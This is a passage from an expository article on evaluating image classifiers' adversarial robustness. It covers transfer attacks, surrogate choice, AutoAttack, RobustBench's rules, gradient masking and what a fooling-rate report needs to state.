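On at least 29.7% of the images, DRA must fool the defended network while LTP does not. Each of these images has a harmful perturbation within the budget that LTP's low success rate did not reveal. DRA was slightly weaker than LTP on Inception-v3, so an attack's rank on ordinary networks does not reliably predict its rank on a defended one.

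DRA's success does not contradict the robustness that Wong and colleagues reported, because its L∞ 16 budget is four to eight times the one used to train the model. Their tests also suggest that LTP is far from the strongest attack on these classifiers. PGD with full access caused 56.6% error on the first classifier at L∞ 2 and 69.8% on the second at L∞ 4, both far above LTP's 41.1%, although LTP had many times the budget. The images differ, but easier images are unlikely to explain all of a gap that wide.

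### Choosing the surrogate

How informative a transfer test is depends on the surrogate, the network used to build the perturbations. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 architectures with free adversarial training and compared them with ordinary versions. They built perturbations on eight small networks and tested them on 16 larger ones. Half the networks in each group were adversarially trained. The attack combined momentum with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a black image to the photograph. The table gives the average accuracy under attack on 2,000 validation images at L∞ 16.

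| Surrogate | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |

A researcher who used only ordinary surrogates would have measured the adversarially trained targets' accuracy as 35 points higher than it was under the better-matched attack. Comparing results within one column rules out differences in clean accuracy as the explanation. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training gives networks similar features, and therefore similar weaknesses.

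The effect is smaller at the budgets the defences are meant for. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet defences at an L∞ budget of 4. One of the strongest, LGV, fooled an ordinary model on 87.4% of images and an adversarially trained model from 2020 on 2.2%. Using robust surrogates raised success rates by 6.5 points on average. Against the most robust models, it raised the success rate of BASES, which reweights a group of surrogates based on the target's responses to queries, from 1.3% to 12.6%.

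Even 12.6% is low compared with the rate for white-box attacks, which at the same budget fool about a quarter of the images that Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B classifies correctly. Djilani and colleagues also found that models trained to resist strong white-box attacks resist black-box attacks well. The results for LTP show that resistance to black-box attacks does not imply resistance to strong white-box attacks.

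### AutoAttack

Per-image tests used to vary as much as transfer tests, because every research group chose its own step sizes, losses and numbers of steps. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, fixes these choices. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, describe it as the standard benchmark for robustness, and note that a network trained against one attack may still fail under others. AutoAttack therefore combines four:

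1. **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. It begins with large steps, and when progress stalls it halves them and returns to the best point so far.
2. **Targeted APGD** repeats the search for nine wrong classes, using a different loss.
3. **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a wrong class, and succeeds if that perturbation is within the budget.
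4. **Square Attack** changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses the network's output scores and no gradients.

The second loss guards against a particular failure of the first. Cross-entropy gives almost no gradient when the network is nearly certain of the true class, and a network can become nearly certain just by multiplying its logits by a large constant. Its predictions stay the same, but rounding turns the gradient into zero. Targeted APGD avoids this by dividing one difference of logits by another. With $z_y$ for the true class, $z_t$ for the target and $z_{(1)}, z_{(3)}, z_{(4)}$ for the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits:

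$$\ell_t=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}$$

Suppose the four highest logits are 8, 5, 4 and 2, with the true class first and the target second. The loss is −3/5, or −0.6. If the network multiplies every logit by 100, the loss is −300/500, still −0.6. The loss rises above zero once the target's logit exceeds the true class's.

FAB treats the network as approximately linear. For an L∞ budget, it estimates the distance to the boundary with class t as

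$$\frac{z_y-z_t}{\|\nabla_x z_y-\nabla_x z_t\|_1}$$

where the L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient. A gap of 3 between the logits and a gradient norm of 1.5 give a distance of 2. FAB moves to the estimated boundary and repeats the calculation there, because the real network is not linear.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to fool the classifier with. In the standard version, an image that withstands all four attacks goes through up to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries. The result is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Djilani and colleagues point out that computing the exact value is intractable in general, even for single-layer networks.

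### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench ranks defences using AutoAttack. It accepts only classifiers whose gradients with respect to the image are generally non-zero, whose output is deterministic, and which don't run an optimisation procedure while classifying an image. Each rule excludes something that can make gradient attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. Zero gradients give an attack no direction, randomness makes the direction noisy, and an optimisation loop makes the direction take far more computation to find.

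The rules exclude defences such as DiffPure and randomised smoothing, which use random noise. Smoothing provides a mathematical guarantee for each image, which can still support claims about its robustness. AutoAttack's result is more believable for a model that follows the rules, though following them does not make the model robust.

RobustBench also lets results from other attacks replace AutoAttack's. It lists the lowest known robust accuracy for each model and invites outside researchers to submit lower figures from attacks designed for that model. It pays special attention to models for which AutoAttack gives a warning, for example when Square Attack fools the model on images that the gradient attacks missed.

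AutoAttack and RobustBench both use fixed budgets, such as L∞ 4 for ImageNet, mainly because robust accuracy only makes sense if the perturbed image still belongs to its original class, and a small budget ensures this. A fixed budget also makes attacks easy to combine, since each one either succeeds within the limit or fails, and it lets an attack stop at its first success. But a single number doesn't show how accuracy changes with the budget, so Dong and colleagues prefer curves of accuracy against budget.

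A classifier that gives every image the same label would have the best possible fooling rate, zero, because no perturbation can change its prediction. Robust accuracy avoids this problem because it measures how often a classifier labels perturbed images correctly.

### Adaptive attacks and signs of gradient masking

A fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses that an attacker who studies the defence would find. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one conference. Seven relied on gradients that misled attacks, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two were PGD training, from Mądry and colleagues, and cascade training, from Na and colleagues.

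Two of their techniques are still common. The first is for defences with a step that has no useful gradient, such as rounding every pixel value to a multiple of 16. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, but its output is close to its input. The attacker therefore runs the real defence on the forward pass and computes the gradient on the backward pass as if rounding had left the input unchanged. The second is for defences that use randomness. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws to find a perturbation that works on most of them.

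Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence is masking its gradients:

- A single-step attack causes more errors than a multi-step one.
- A black-box attack causes more errors than a white-box one, as with the 2016 Inception-v3.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images, although it could replace the whole photograph.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed.
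- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful. The same Inception-v3 showed this sign too.

The first sign applies only to white-box attacks. FGSM often transfers better than I-FGSM, so its small lead over I-FGSM on the adversarially trained model in the 2026 benchmark is not evidence of masking. A defence can also fail without clearly showing any of the signs, particularly if researchers use too few attack steps, as in the ten-step tests of adversarial logit pairing.

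By 2020, most researchers who proposed defences tried to attack them adaptively. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless broke all 13 published defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). No single attack worked on all of them. The researchers had to work out what each defence depended on and choose a loss that targeted it directly, so they doubt that an automatic test can replace this work.

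A generator retrained on the defended model is only a limited adaptive attack, because it learns from the model's gradients. If gradient masking causes PGD to fail, it will probably lower the retrained generator's fooling rate too. A transferred generator avoids this problem because it was trained on another network's gradients. If it fools the model more often than the retrained one does, as happened with Baytaş and Deb's CIFAR-100 classifier, the researcher has good reason to suspect masking or a failed training run.

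A researcher can use the same two techniques to make the retrained generator a fair test. The training loop should include the whole defence, with a stand-in gradient for any step that lacks one and an average over any randomness. If the defence penalises a side effect, as Democratic Training does with low entropy, the generator's loss should discourage it too.

### Recent criticism of the standards

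Newer criticism mostly concerns what standard evaluations leave out. Djilani and colleagues looked at the 20 highest-ranked ImageNet defences on RobustBench at L∞ 4 and found that none of their designers had considered whether the model could help attackers as a surrogate. RobustBench also offers its most robust models for download, so an attacker can easily obtain a well-matched surrogate. Awad and colleagues argue that evaluations should measure both how well a model resists perturbations and how well perturbations built on it transfer to other models.

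This is a sensible addition, but it concerns the risk that one model creates for others. It gives no reason to doubt the model's own robust accuracy as measured with AutoAttack.

Djilani and colleagues also criticise black-box research, where large perturbation budgets, old architectures and undefended targets are still common. They traced ten theories of why perturbations transfer and judged that most rested on tests of this kind. Transfer attacks that look nearly unbeatable at L∞ 16 may therefore be a weak test at L∞ 4. A defence can pass at L∞ 4 using only ordinary PGD training.

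### When to test with a generator

The generator's clearest advantage is speed, since AutoAttack may take thousands of passes through the model on an image that resists it. This speed makes it practical to compare many models. Nakka and Alahi tested 41 ImageNet models on 5,000 images each, whereas earlier work on similar generators had used fewer than five target models.

A generator can also cover the whole validation set, but this adds little precision. The 5,000 images that RobustBench uses already give a sampling error of about 0.7 percentage points for an accuracy near 50%. The same model's accuracy often differs by tens of points between attacks, so using extra computation for a stronger attack usually helps more than testing more images.

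The third argument is that transferred attacks are realistic. Many attackers cannot see a model's weights or send it thousands of queries, and a generator trained on a public model represents their situation well. A low transferred fooling rate is therefore relevant evidence for a company concerned only with such attackers. But a realistic attacker would also choose the best surrogate and method available. Against that attacker, the adversarially trained model in the 2026 benchmark was far less robust than a test with LTP alone would have suggested.

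A generator is usually a weaker attack than a per-image search. Baytaş and Deb's CIFAR-10 classifier was 45 percentage points more accurate against a newly trained AdvGAN generator than against a 100-step per-image attack.

The result also depends on how well the generator trained. In the benchmark's most striking case, HGD's error was 1.4% under ADA and 97.3% under LTP, at the same budget and on the same images. A researcher who tested HGD only with ADA would call it nearly perfect. The success of Baluja and Fischer's generators varied almost as widely across target classes on a single undefended network.

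A useful control is to train the same generator, with the same settings and amount of computation, on an undefended copy of the network. If the generator fails there too, its failure on the defended network is not evidence that the defence works. If it fools the undefended copy but not the defended network, the defence has at least made this generator's task harder.

A generator is therefore most useful for finding failures. Measuring its fooling rate takes little computation, and a high rate is conclusive evidence that the defence fails, because every changed label comes from a perturbation that worked. A low rate is a reason to test the defence with AutoAttack and then with an attack designed for it.

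### What a report of a fooling rate must state

Readers can interpret a fooling rate only if they know how the researchers obtained it. LGV illustrates the problem. Djilani and colleagues report a success rate of 2.2% for it on an adversarially trained ImageNet model, and Wang and colleagues report 44.6% on another. The two studies used different models, different budgets and different definitions of success. Seven details would let a reader make sense of such a gap:

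- **Norm.** An L∞ limit and an L2 limit allow different perturbations, and a network can resist one much better than the other.
- **Pixel scale.** The number given for a budget means little without it. Wang and colleagues also recommend saving perturbed images as ordinary image files before testing, because files store whole numbers and rounding can weaken a perturbation.
- **Image set.** The report should give the source and number of images, and say whether it leaves out those that the model misclassifies when clean. Results on easy photographs are not comparable with results on the validation set.
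- **Label compared.** Djilani and colleagues compare the new prediction with the old one. Wang and colleagues compare it with the true label, and *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) defines even "fooling rate" as the share of images misclassified.
- **Attacker's access.** This includes the surrogate, how its owners trained it, and the number of attempts per image, which was 40 for Nakka and Alahi's highest rates. The exact weights matter too, since Wang and colleagues note that newer versions of the standard ResNet weights are more robust than older ones.
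- **Whether the generator was retrained.** If it was, the report should say for how long and with what loss, and give the same generator's rate on an undefended network.
- **Clean accuracy, on the same images.** Without it, nobody can separate the errors an attack caused from those that were already there. It also reveals defences that gain stability by giving up accuracy. In *CAAD 2018*, two new defences held up better under a strong attack than the leading ones from 2017, but one of them classified only 77.8% of clean images correctly.

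With invented numbers, a complete statement might read: "We retrained GAP for ten epochs on the defended ResNet-50, with full access to its weights, at L∞ 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. The resulting universal perturbation changed 12.4% of predicted labels across all 50,000 validation images, saved as PNG files, and reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 70.3%. The same generator, trained the same way on an undefended ResNet-50, changed 85.0% of labels."
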